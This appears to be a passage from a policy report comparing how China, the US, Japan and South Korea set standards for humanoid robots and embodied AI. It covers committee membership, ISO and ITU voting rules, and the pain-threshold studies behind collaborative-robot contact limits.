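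State money could give even the recommended standards some force. *Embodied AI*, a report for the German think tank MERICS (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), describes state venture funds that are to invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) in robotics and other emerging technologies over 20 years. Some local governments also pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. This money is not a budget for standards, but if funders or public buyers start asking for test results, suppliers will find it hard to ignore the tests. Brokerage analysts already expect firms with reproducible results under the new grading standard to get onto procurement lists more easily, according to 中财网's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026).

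### Who decides in MIIT/TC08

Xie Shaofeng, MIIT's chief engineer, chairs the committee. Its secretary-general comes from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional society under the ministry, which also hosts the secretariat. Two of the other vice-chairs are Wang Xingxing and Peng Zhihui, founders of Unitree and Agibot, the two largest humanoid makers. The remaining two run state-owned innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

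SESEC reports that companies, all Chinese-owned, hold more than half the seats. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes members' employers, which allows a closer count.

| Employer | Seats |
|---|---|
| Robot and component makers | 23 |
| Other companies, such as Huawei, JD.com and China Southern Power Grid | 12 |
| Regional humanoid innovation centres set up as companies | 5 |
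| Universities | 14 |
| MIIT and organisations under it | 12 |
| Other research institutes | 10 |

Companies hold a majority, 40 of the 76 seats, only if the five innovation centres are counted among them. Without the centres, they hold 35, slightly less than half. Some of those 35 are also state-owned, including China Mobile and China Southern Power Grid. The state therefore has a larger role than the usual description of an industry committee under a ministry chair suggests.

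Robot makers still have considerable influence because they know what their machines can do. E Lei said that the thresholds in the national standards emerged from repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and users. Consulting them is a sensible way to avoid impossible requirements, but it also gives manufacturers a chance to settle on minimum requirements that their current models already meet. Unitree and Agibot have an obvious interest in doing so.

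The roster has no trade union, consumer group or insurer. Companies such as JD.com and the appliance maker Haier can speak for buyers, but a warehouse operator and the person working beside the robot can have different interests. The operator may prefer a robot that keeps moving when someone comes near, because every stop slows the work. MIIT publishes drafts for comment, so outsiders have some opportunity to object, but only at a late stage.

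China's Foreign Investment Law promises foreign-invested companies equal participation in standard-setting, but none has a seat on MIIT/TC08. They can comment on the committee's drafts or try to join other committees. A foreign supplier that learns of a requirement only at the comment stage has less time to redesign its product than a competitor that helped write the requirement.

### Rival committees inside China

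China's standards work on embodied AI is not yet unified. The national AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, was working on the subject before MIIT/TC08 existed, and MIIT had already created its own AI committee, MIIT/TC01, in 2024. SESEC sees TC01 as a competitor to SC42 and "speculates" that TC08 will complicate matters further.

SESEC's list of projects supports the suspicion of overlap, though SESEC does not describe an actual dispute. In early 2026, SC42 had eight active projects on embodied AI, on subjects such as data quality, evaluation and trustworthiness. One was a guideline for building training sites, and in November MIIT/TC08 issued a standard on the same subject. SC42 also had a project on grading embodied intelligence, which is listed as cancelled without a reason. TC08 has since published a six-level grading scheme (L0 to L5). TC08, the newer committee, may have taken over the topic,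 or the two committees may have agreed to divide the work.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) connects the two programmes. It runs SC42's secretariat, and one of its engineers, Sun Chuanxing, is both a deputy secretary-general of TC08 and the main liaison for SC42's working group on embodied intelligence. CESI has promised to keep the programmes aligned, but it also has its own projects to protect, including a benchmark called EIbench, so competition is still possible.

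Foreign firms and delegates need to know which committee prevails. SC42 corresponds to the ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, while the national robot committee covers the subjects of ISO/TC 299. An AI committee is likely to treat a humanoid as a model with a body and ask whether its decisions are accurate. Robot engineers tend to start with the moving mass and consider what it could hit. Both questions are necessary, but a grading scheme based on accuracy could give a high mark to a robot that falls dangerously.

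### Are the Chinese standards dual-use by design?

The most serious accusation against the programme is that MIIT/TC08's membership will make humanoids "dual-use by design". Cheung (2025) made it in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, before the committee had published anything.

Cheung's argument is based on the standards committee's membership. One member works for the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state company that supplies the Chinese military with electronics. Others come from Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with deep ties to weapons research. Huawei, ZTE, SenseTime and China Mobile,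 each on at least one US restriction list, also have seats. Cheung infers that military needs will probably influence the standards, and that the resulting robots may have secure communications and resistance to electromagnetic interference. Disaster response could serve as cover, since a robot that clears rubble without a network connection would also be useful in urban combat.

Cheung worked from the November list of 65 names, but all of these institutions are also on the final list of 76. The final list also includes the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, which Cheung does not mention. Counting Harbin and CETC, these institutions hold five seats.

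Cheung wrongly places a research institute of the Ministry of Emergency Management under the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The ministry is a civilian department of the State Council, and in 2018 it took over firefighting and forest units from the armed police. A disaster researcher on the committee is weak evidence of military planning.

The larger difficulty is that who the members are does not show what the standards require. Military requirements might include a radio link that survives jamming, a weapon mount, or shielding well beyond what a factory needs. The published accounts of the Chinese standards describe nothing of this sort. The *Beijing Daily* illustrates the six national standards with robots that hand someone a cup of water or sort parcels, and the standards recommend that a robot slow down near people. MIIT's other projects concern hands, joints, data,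 substations and appliance factories. A claim that these documents contain military requirements would need to quote a specific clause.

The history of the six national standards also does not fit the accusation well, because work on them began under another committee, eight months before MIIT/TC08 existed. However, some TC08 members also worked on the standards. The Beijing innovation centre, which employs E Lei and holds a vice-chair on TC08, led the motion control part. The Jianghuai Advanced Technology Center, another member, helped to draft all six.

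Cheung could have found better support in Chinese law. The Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, calls for military and civilian standards to have more in common. It encourages the armed forces to adopt suitable civilian standards, and it encourages converting suitable military standards into civilian ones. An ordinary standard for a robot's joints may therefore end up in military procurement even if nobody wrote a military requirement into it. Chang and colleagues write that many Chinese robot firms try to keep their distance from military work, but may find this harder as the state pushes civilian and military industry together. In 2022, Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and others against putting weapons on general-purpose robots.

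American robotics has similar defence ties. The Pentagon has preferred commercial standards to its own specifications since 1994, and the US military research agency DARPA paid for the early development of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, developed test methods for bomb-disposal and rescue robots that both soldiers and firefighters use. If contributors' defence ties were enough to make a standard military, much of American robotics would count as military too.

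The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Cheung's, that people from defence institutions help write China's humanoid standards and that the army will be able to use the results. The prediction about surveillance has firmer support in the text of the proposed ethics standard, which would tie each robot to a code that nobody can alter. Such a code helps investigators trace a robot after an accident, but it could also help the authorities keep track of its owner.

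### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of MIIT. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, does measurement research and coordinates the government's work on standards, but it cannot order a private committee to start a project. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use privately developed standards wherever practical. ANSI accredits the organisations that write them.

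As a result, each organisation works on the part that its members care about. A3 covers industrial robots. The 2025 edition of its main safety standard, R15.06, adopts the text of ISO 10218, so the American and international rules for factory arms are now largely the same. UL 3300 covers robots for service, education and entertainment. ASTM's committee F45 writes test methods for mobile and legged robots with help from NIST researchers. In 2025 an IEEE study group on humanoids, led by Aaron Prather of ASTM, identified three areas that needed work: how to classify the machines, how to measure their stability, and how they should behave around people.

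Under ANSI's rules, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, a safeguard that MIIT/TC08's roster lacks. Robot and component makers hold 23 of TC08's 76 seats, which is just within that limit, but they would exceed it if the count included the five innovation centres and the carmaker XPeng, which also builds humanoids. American committees must also answer objections and allow appeals. These procedures are slow and protect only those who take part. Members usually pay their own expenses, so a small union or start-up may be entitled to take part but unable to afford it.

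The bigger weakness is that nobody sets priorities. If no company wants to pay for work on how humanoids fall, that work is delayed. A ministry that lists 52 urgent standards may choose badly, but it can notice a missing standard and assign someone to develop it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 discusses robotics mainly as a matter of manufacturing, and recommends that government and industry meet to identify supply-chain problems. It contains no list of standards for robots and sets no programme or target date for humanoids. In its sections on foreign policy, the plan alleges that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and calls on American officials to resist such influence in international bodies. It also calls for the United States to export complete packages of AI technology, including standards, to its allies.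 The plan proposes that NIST work on national AI standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture.

US federal spending on robot standards is modest and hard to separate from spending on other AI work. In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million investment in two AI centres run with the non-profit research organisation MITRE, one of which focuses on manufacturing. The government has been quicker to restrict imports. Its July 2026 ban bars new foreign-made humanoids from the country but sets no safety requirements for American ones.

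### Japan

Japan's economy ministry, METI, oversees the country's industrial standards and funds much of the research behind them. The Japanese Industrial Standards Committee, which represents Japan in ISO, operates within the ministry, while trade associations and technical experts do most of the drafting. This arrangement is closer to China's than to America's, though Japan has not announced anywhere near a hundred standards for humanoids.

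Japan's strength is experience with robots that work near frail people. The care-robot programme that fed into ISO 13482 paid for testing as well as drafting, and a robot safety centre in Tsukuba gave manufacturers a place to try out the methods. Japan then turned to the organisations that run robots. Its national standard JIS Y 1001, published in 2019, sets out how businesses that provide services with robots should manage safety, and ISO based its own standard, ISO 31101, on that work. Unlike a product standard, this approach assumes that a well-designed robot can still be dangerous in the wrong building or under a careless operator, so it covers who trains the staff and who investigates near misses. That makes it a useful starting point for humanoids, which may change jobs from one week to the next.

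In June 2025 Japan's government adopted a new strategy for international standards, its first in 19 years, with digital technology and AI among the priorities. Most of the new money, however, goes to technology. METI's budget for fiscal 2026 included about ¥387 billion for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and "physical AI", its term for AI in machines. NEDO, the national agency for industrial research, has backed a project worth about ¥20 billion in which the AI Robot Association is to build a shared data platform for robot models. The association, led by Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University, brings together companies and academics. If many Japanese manufacturers use the platform, its data format could become a de facto standard.

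### South Korea

South Korea has organised its humanoid programme around the K-Humanoid Alliance, which the industry ministry formed in April 2025 with about 40 companies and universities, including LG Electronics, Doosan Robotics and Rainbow Robotics. The members plan to develop a common AI model for robots by 2028, and aim to build a humanoid that weighs less than 60 kilograms, can carry more than 20 kilograms and has over 50 independently moving joints. The ministry expected public and private investment to exceed 1 trillion won by 2030, and put its own robotics budget for 2025 at about 200 billion won.

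These are product targets, but they could influence standards. Firms that share an AI model will need compatible data and control commands, which they can get most easily by agreeing on a format within the alliance. The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, which represents the country in ISO and IEC, is attached to the same ministry, so a format that works could become a national standard fairly quickly.

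South Korea has also shown how a country can write safety rules for one use at a time. Until November 2023, delivery robots needed special permission to travel on pavements. An amendment to the country's law on intelligent robots then opened pavements to models that pass an operational safety certification. The certification covers 16 test items and is available for robots that weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel no faster than 15 kilometres per hour. Regulators had to decide what a pedestrian could reasonably expect of an approaching robot, but they did not have to define robots in general or wait for a complete set of standards.

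South Korean industry also has a route into the drafting through Boston Dynamics, in which Hyundai Motor Group holds a majority stake. Boston Dynamics engineers have helped to write ISO 25785-1, the draft safety standard for balancing industrial robots, so the company's practical knowledge reaches ISO partly through American experts.

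## How a national draft becomes an international standard

A country that wants others to adopt its robot standard can take it to ISO or the ITU. ISO holds ballots in which a minority of countries can block a text. The ITU can approve a technical text about two months after a study group agrees to it, if no member raises a substantive objection. In both bodies, the people who write the first draft settle much of the content before members decide.

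### From proposal to publication at ISO

The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, set out the stages. A project starts with a *new work item proposal*, usually from a national body. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's participating members then vote, normally within 12 weeks. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a committee as large as ISO/TC 299, at least five members must also commit experts. China therefore cannot start a robotics project there unless at least four other countries also commit experts.

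The experts write a *working draft* without any national vote. ISO's project on humanoid datasets was at this stage in April 2026, according to the Serbian institute ISS. The committee usually then circulates this draft to its members as a *committee draft*. ISO 25785-1, on industrial robots that actively balance, had reached this stage by June. Members send comments, and the committee's leaders look for consensus. In ISO, consensus means that no important interest keeps opposing a substantial point, so it does not require unanimity. If the leaders are unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds majority can be enough.

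The *enquiry draft* goes to every ISO member, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO does not count abstentions or votes against that lack technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO publishes it. Otherwise, members have eight weeks to vote on a *final draft*, which must meet the same thresholds.

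A participating member can also skip the early stages by submitting an existing standard directly as an enquiry draft under the fast-track procedure. China used this route for its wireless security standard, WAPI, and could use it again for the national humanoid standards that take effect in April 2027. Voters on a fast-track text can demand changes, but they did not help choose its structure or test methods.

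### How many votes pass or block a text

ISO/TC 299 has 33 participating members. If all of them vote on a new proposal, it needs 22 votes in favour, so 12 votes against are enough to defeat it. An enquiry draft is harder to pass, and the votes needed to pass or block it depend on who else votes.

| Votes on an enquiry draft | Committee members' votes needed to pass | Committee members' votes that block |
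|---|---|---|
| All 33 members vote, and nobody else | 25 | 9 |
| 24 members vote and 9 abstain | 18 | 7 |
| All 33 members vote, and 11 other ISO members vote in favour | 22 | 12 |

In the first case, the 22 votes in favour meet the two-thirds requirement, but the draft fails because the 11 votes against are a third of the total, above the limit of a quarter. Votes in favour from outside the committee lower the share against. In the last case, they bring the total to 44, so the 11 votes against are exactly a quarter and the draft passes. Twelve committee members can always block a draft, however many outsiders vote for it, because only 21 of the committee's 33 members are then left in favour, which is less than two-thirds.

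China has one vote and would need eight allies to stop a text in the first case. European countries could find nine votes more easily, since all 27 EU members have national bodies that may vote on an enquiry draft. This gives some support to the old American complaint about European bloc voting. But a blocking minority can only delay a text or force changes to it. If ISO 25785-1 failed its enquiry vote, makers of balancing robots would still lack an ISO safety standard for factories, and national standards would be more likely to take its place.

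### What happens before the vote

The proposer's draft is usually the text everyone else comments on. If it measures safety by how quickly a robot stops, comments will tend to focus on the right stopping time, even though a two-legged robot that stops abruptly may fall on someone.

The project leader decides how to turn comments into new wording. The committee appoints a convenor, for up to three years at a time, to run the working group's meetings and judge whether it has reached consensus. Both are supposed to set aside their national positions, but even a neutral leader has to decide how much discussion each comment deserves.

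A country can also have far more weight in a working group, through its experts, than it has in a ballot. Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that 40 to 50 experts were to attend a meeting in Barcelona on humanoid safety, including ISO 25785-1. A country that sent nine people to a meeting of 45 would supply a fifth of the experts, compared with 3% of the votes in TC 299. Experts take part in a personal capacity and working groups decide by consensus, so the nine would not have nine votes, but they could draft more clauses, bring more test results and follow every subgroup. ISO lets a committee limit the number of experts from each country, which is a sensible protection if one delegation starts to dominate.

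### How the ITU approves a Recommendation

The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Study groups write them, and can first set up a focus group to explore a new subject. The focus group approves its own reports and specifications by consensus and passes them to the study group, which may adopt, rewrite or ignore them.

A focus group cannot approve standards because its participants need not belong to the ITU. People can join FG-EAI, the focus group on embodied AI, without representing a government or company that has accepted the ITU's rules. If the group could approve standards, a firm could fill it with its own staff and bypass the governments that must decide whether to use them. A focus group can still set the agenda. It chooses the topics, writes the first definitions and hands over nearly finished texts, while members who disagree have to draft alternatives from scratch.

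Most technical texts then go through the "alternative approval process". The study group consents to a draft, and members have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typographical errors, the ITU treats the text as approved. Substantive comments lead to further review. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through a slower "traditional" process, in which the ITU consults governments and a single government can stop approval at the final meeting.

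The first Recommendation on embodied AI, F.748.66, took the quicker route. Experts produced a draft at an online meeting on 5–8 August 2025. Study Group 21 (SG21), which covers multimedia, consented to it in Geneva in October, and it became a Recommendation on 14 December. A Recommendation on robots for inspecting transport tunnels went through the traditional process, according to the monthly list in ISO (2026). SG21 had expected to take the first formal decision in October 2025, and final approval came on 17 July 2026.

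An ISO standard needs the support of a large majority of those who vote, but under the ITU's quicker process a text can pass because nobody who would object has read it. This helps a persistent sponsor in a study group to which few Western robot makers send engineers. It also makes ITU approval weaker evidence than ISO approval that other countries intend to use the text.

### The ITU's first definition of embodied AI

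According to its official page, ITU's *Requirements and framework for embodied artificial intelligence systems* (F.748.66, 2025) provides a definition, a common framework, and technical requirements for design, evaluation and interoperability. One of its examples is a shop where robots monitor stock, talk to customers and handle goods, with computing shared between the robot, local equipment and the cloud.

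*43国专家本周聚首杭州滨江，具身智能标准焦点组首次走出日内瓦* (颉, 涂 and 李, 2026), a report on a Hangzhou news site, credits China with leading the work and describes the Recommendation as the first international definition of embodied AI. According to the ITU's summary, the AI's physical body "interacts autonomously" with the world. Like MIIT's draft definition of humanoids, this wording could exclude remotely controlled robots.

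The definition is not settled, even inside the ITU. Two months after its approval, SG21 set up FG-EAI, which has since started its own analysis of terms and a glossary, neither of which has a Chinese editor. China's text has the advantage of coming first, but anyone who dislikes the definition has a second chance to change it.

SG21 has also taken up projects on collecting data from remotely controlled robots and on benchmarking embodied AI. The benchmarking project covers much the same ground as the Chinese test standard that took effect in June 2026. CAICT, the research institute under MIIT, led the drafting of that standard. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, told the *Economic Information Daily* that the standard would provide a common basis for measuring ability. In October 2025 Wei was also vice-chair of one of SG21's working parties. The Chinese method is therefore a likely source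 for the international one, although only comparing the two texts could confirm this.

### How the embodied AI focus group began

FG-EAI grew out of a half-day workshop in Geneva on 10 October 2025, during SG21's meeting. The ITU's programme, *Embodied AI and Multimedia Technology Standards* (2025), lists speakers from Boston Dynamics, the American chipmaker Broadcom, the Swiss university EPFL and several Chinese organisations. Wei gave the opening talk, on what embodied AI is and why it matters to the ITU.

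SG21 then created an ad hoc group to decide what to do next. ITU's *SG21 ad hoc group on Embodied AI future directions Terms of Reference* (2025) gave the group nine months and set a deadline of the end of December for suggestions. The options included setting up a focus group, writing more standards based on F.748.66, working jointly with other bodies and avoiding duplication, and giving priority to human oversight and transparency. On 22 December the ITU secretariat opened a consultation on setting up a focus group, with replies due by 30 January 2026. SG21 established FG-EAI on 19 February, four months after the workshop.

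The new group's mandate covers only embodied AI "for multimedia technologies", because a focus group cannot have a wider remit than its parent. The group has interpreted "multimedia" broadly. One of its projects concerns robots that remove foreign objects from gas-insulated switchgear, the sealed high-voltage equipment in electrical substations. These robots use cameras, but few engineers would call their work multimedia. Other bodies could cite the mandate's wording to object if the group started writing mechanical safety limits, but none of its project titles so far suggests that it plans to.

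People from Chinese organisations hold influential posts at every stage of the process. A CAICT expert chairs FG-EAI. In October 2025 another CAICT employee, Yuntao Wang, was rapporteur for the part of SG21 that produced F.748.66, and Noah Luo of Huawei chaired SG21. Its vice-chairs included people from Nokia and Ericsson. None of these officers can approve a text alone, but when a Chinese contributor presents a proposal, the chair will usually already know of it.

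### The Hangzhou meeting

FG-EAI held its third full meeting, and its first outside Geneva, in Hangzhou on 13–16 October 2026. *43国专家齐聚杭州 合力推进具身智能国际标准建设* (张 and 崔, 2026) reports that nearly 400 experts attended from 43 countries, including the United States, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Switzerland, but does not break the total down by country. The many Chinese robot firms near Hangzhou could attend cheaply, so most of the attendees could have been Chinese even with 43 countries represented.

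The participants had 104 documents to consider. 颉 and colleagues reported on the eve of the meeting that two specifications were awaiting the group's approval. One sets out how to collect data from several kinds of sensor so that others can use it, and its editors work for CAICT and a research institute of the oil company PetroChina. The other is the switchgear specification, from China's State Grid and the Chilean electricity company CGE. Chinese coverage from that week gives the agenda and attendance but not the decisions. Even if the group approved both texts, they are documents for SG21 to consider and not yet Recommendations.

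The organisers openly described the meeting as a channel for turning Chinese innovations into international standards. Delegates were also to visit a local robot showroom and the finals of a robotics competition. A CAICT official told the *Hangzhou Daily* that China was moving from innovating in embodied AI to proposing topics for international standards and organising cooperation on them. This is not improper, since every country that hosts a standards meeting hopes to benefit.

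The next full meetings are due in February or March 2027 and in June 2027. The group's one-year term will probably end before the June meeting, in which case SG21 would have to extend the term.

### Who edits the focus group's documents

ITU's *Agreed and updated work programme, including latest references* (2026), dated 23 July, lists 22 planned documents and their editors. Twelve of these documents have editors from Chinese organisations. The table counts a document once for each country where an editor's employer is based, so some documents are counted more than once.

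| Employer's country | Documents | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | Data, connectivity, power grids, logistics, homes, human–machine interaction |
| South Korea | 5 | Glossary, architecture, gap analysis, roadmap, manufacturing |
| Japan | 5 | Accessibility, dependability, gap analysis, roadmap |
| Spain | 3 | Accessibility, dependability |
| India | 2 | Accessibility |
| United States | 1 | Analysis of terminology |
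| Chile | 1 | Switchgear robots, with China |

The table leaves out a report on human-centred validation, whose editor gave no employer.

Robot makers play a smaller part than the subject would suggest. Ten of the 12 documents with Chinese editors have at least one from CAICT or from a state-owned company such as State Grid, China Mobile or China Telecom. Unitree and UBTech each help edit only one. No American robot maker edits any document, although Boston Dynamics had spoken at the workshop. Network operators and power companies have more experience at the ITU than robot firms, and they have reasons to want robots that depend on their networks or work in their substations.

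One of the connectivity documents shows how a domestic practice could spread abroad. It would divide a robot's control into three levels, with general reasoning in the cloud, task planning in nearby equipment and real-time control in the robot. In *中国移动牵头服务于具身智能的云边端协同ITU-T国际标准立项*, a text supplied by China Mobile, 赵, 苏 and 唐 (2026) say the design will turn the company's experience with optical-fibre networks in China into a solution for the whole world. The design assumes that a robot can safely do without its planner for as long as the connection is down, which may be true if the robot is standing in an empty corridor but is less obviously true if it is helping someone out of a chair.

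The company also calls the project an "international standard", due in December 2026. The focus group can publish only a specification then, and SG21 would still have to approve a Recommendation based on it. Such announcements inflate the counts of Chinese "international standards" in both Chinese publicity and Western warnings.

The number of editors shows who volunteered and which subjects they cared about, but not whose ideas will end up in the text, because an editor has to record what the group agrees. The documents also differ in importance. South Korean editors lead the glossary and the reference architecture, which can affect all the other documents, while a list of uses for robots in power grids may affect hardly anyone outside that industry.

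An employer's nationality can also mislead. The switchgear specification has a co-editor from the Chilean company CGE, but China's State Grid has owned CGE since 2021, so the specification has less foreign backing than it appears to have. A shared employer does not prove a shared plan, though some of the same people work at both the national and international levels. *China Science Daily* reported that Cheng Baoping of China Mobile spoke on a panel at the July 2026 annual meeting of MIIT/TC08, China's humanoid standards committee. An editor of two FG-EAI documents has the same name and employer.

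The timing of the drafts may be more revealing than the number of editors. By July the ITU had recorded agreed drafts for only five of the 22 documents, on terminology, architecture and accessibility. None of the 12 documents with Chinese editors was among them. Less than 12 weeks later, two of those 12 were up for approval in Hangzhou. The two may simply be short, or their editors may have brought text that their employers had already written for domestic use, which would leave other participants little time to examine it.

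### Robot projects in other committees

Some robot projects go through neither ISO/TC 299 nor FG-EAI. ISO, IEC and the ITU publish a joint monthly list of new work, partly to reduce duplication (ANSI, 2026). The December 2025 list (ISO, 2025) includes a proposal for design guidelines for a "biomimetic humanoid agent". It went to ISO/TC 266, the committee on biomimetics, or engineering that imitates living things. The ballot opened on 24 December and was due to close on 18 March 2026, and the project joined the committee's programme on 2 April. ISO put it on a 36-month schedule, so it may not be finished until 2029. According to ISO's *Design guidelines for biomimetic humanoid agent*, the standard will define the term and give general principles but no specific requirements. It could still give ISO a second definition of a humanoid, written by people who do not specialise in robot safety.

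The same December list includes a proposal on medical electrical equipment with some autonomy, from a working group that TC 299 shares with the IEC. The July 2026 list includes two proposals to the IEC's committee TC 129, one for a docking system for drones that inspect substations and one for wheeled robots that inspect substations outdoors. IEC members had until October to vote on them.

These lists identify the manager of each ISO committee but not the country that made a proposal, so they cannot be used to count Chinese or American initiatives. National bodies see the proposer's name on the ballot form, but outsiders who infer the proposer from the manager's name or address may mistake the person who handles the paperwork for the sponsor.

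The lists are more useful for spotting overlaps. In July 2026 the IEC was voting on substation robots, FG-EAI was working on four documents about robots in power grids, and MIIT was proposing a Chinese standard for humanoids in substations. The projects cover different machines, and some overlap is normal in a new field. But a sponsor whose text fails in one body can take a similar text to another, and a manufacturer may be able to choose whichever finished document is easier to meet.

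## How safety limits and tests are set

A committee setting safety rules for robots that work near people has to decide how hard a machine may press on someone, how fast it may move and how much distance it must keep. Few laboratories have measured what people can tolerate, so if one country produces usable figures first, others may well adopt them. Germany produced the first usable figures for robot arms, and they are now in the main international standard for industrial robots, although later measurements suggest that many of them are too high.

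### The pain study in Mainz

In 2009, Germany's statutory accident insurers, who pay for injuries at work, published a recommendation on robots that share a workspace with people. Their research institute, IFA, had taken the first limits from published injury data. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the insurers' federation (DGUV), these limits covered impact force, clamping force and pressure on the skin. The insurers then paid for a study at the University of Mainz to find out when pressure begins to hurt.

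DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes tests on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. Researchers held each body part still and pressed a metal plunger, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, against 29 points from the forehead to the calf. They increased the force steadily until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful (DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015)). They measured every point three times.

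The force at which volunteers felt pain varied widely from person to person. At the chewing muscle, half felt pain by 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and nine in ten by 26 newtons. At the tip of the index finger, the figures were 58 and 102 newtons. Men and metal workers tolerated more force than the others, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, so pain came well before injury in nearly every case. The researchers warned that the results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

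A standard needs one limit for each part of the body. Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report for the same insurers, that the German guidance and the ISO document both use the third quartile of the measured thresholds. Three-quarters of the volunteers had therefore felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit, so a robot pressing that hard would hurt most people like them, though it would seldom bruise them. People often describe these figures as limits for the onset of pain, which could wrongly suggest that a robot within them does not hurt.

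Only the pressure limits for clamping came from Mainz. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that ISO estimated the other limits, for impacts and for blunt surfaces, from the literature and treated them as preliminary. For brief impacts anywhere except the head, the committee set the limits at twice those for clamping, because the body tolerates a short load better than a sustained one.

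### How the German limits spread

ISO published the limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a technical specification for collaborative industrial robots. According to a note in the specification, the values were "expected to evolve in future editions". The American robotics association published the text as a technical report the same year, Japan followed in 2017, and China made it a recommended national standard, GB/T 36008, in 2018. This brought German pain thresholds into a Chinese standard seven years before China began writing its first standards for humanoids.

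ISO confirmed the specification without changes in 2022. In February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, it published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that Annex M of the second part keeps the contact limits unchanged. Under the new edition, however, an engineer can no longer treat a collaborative robot as safe for shared work because of its design alone, and has to assess the whole application, including the tool and the task. This is sensible because a robot with a rounded arm can still be dangerous if it holds a knife.

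Roberta Nelson Shea, convenor of the working group behind the revision, works for Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative robots (The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025)). Such companies gain from limits that let robots move at a useful speed, but they also know most about how the machines behave. The numbers probably lasted more because they were much harder to challenge than the wording of a draft, since a delegate who doubted them needed volunteers, an ethics committee and several years to produce better ones.

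The Mainz results also influenced a new category of small robots. A "Class I" robot in ISO 10218-1:2025 has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The standard allows its safety functions to be less reliable than those of larger robots. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, trace the 50-newton ceiling to Mainz and write that it is below the pain limits for every part of the body studied. That may be true of the published limits, but nine in ten of the volunteers felt pain at the chewing muscle by 26 newtons.

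### What later studies found

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg ran three more studies for the German insurers. One group of ten people repeated the Mainz procedure on the same type of machine. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports tests on 90 men in South Korea at 15 points. The table compares third-quartile pressures for clamping, in newtons per square centimetre, at seven of those points. Hand values are for the non-dominant hand.

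| Body part | ISO limit, from Mainz | Korean men | Fraunhofer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 124 | 110 |
| Shoulder joint | 160 | 93 | 60 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 91 | 40 |
| Palm | 260 | 119 | 70 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 234 | 180 |
| Thigh | 250 | 94 | 80 |
| Shin | 220 | 145 | 210 |

The two teams' pressure values differ most at soft parts of the body. Behrens and Pliske found a much smaller difference in total force, which suggests that the teams measured or calculated pressure differently and that their volunteers were about equally sensitive. They did not believe the Mainz pressures represented people's real pain thresholds, and strongly recommended using their own values in future standards.

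A study of ten people is too small to overturn a study of 100. But the Korean values were also below the ISO limits at 14 of the 15 points, even though the Korean team told its volunteers to wait for more pain. They were to stop at four or five on a ten-point scale, about half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The Korean sample was young, and men under 30 felt pain sooner than older men, by as much as 32% at the base of the neck, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of more than 60% at the thigh.

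Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 Korean men in their twenties at all 29 points and recorded when pain began and when the men could bear no more. They report that pain began below the ISO limits and became unbearable above them. The researchers, two of whom worked for the robot safety company Safetics, think that limits based on the onset of pain make robots too slow. Their results could support either lower or higher limits. Measurements can show what a given pressure feels like, but a committee still has to decide how much pain a worker should accept so that a robot can move faster.

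To test impacts, the Fraunhofer team swung a pendulum at volunteers who wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense up. ISO's rule of doubling the clamping limits to get impact limits was too simple. The force that caused pain in an impact was 1.2 times the painful clamping force at the breastbone, but 2.8 times at a finger joint. At 14 of the 25 points tested below the head, the factor was less than two. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a joint Korean and German study of 37 men, compared three sets of impact limits for the upper arm and thigh and found that ISO's were the highest.

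Behrens and colleagues later combined results from 112 people and found that men and women have different thresholds in some parts of the body. Their statistical model can calculate a limit for any mix of men and women and any percentile. A committee could use it to choose, for example, a limit that only one person in ten would find painful. The committee would then have to publicly defend both that choice and the slower robots that would result.

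These studies have not yet changed the international limits, and engineers still use a table from 2016 that its writers expected to change. DGUV says that the relevant committees have received the German results and will consider them in the next revision. ISO's project on new thresholds, ISO 15066-1, began only in June 2025 (DIN's *Collaborative Safety*).

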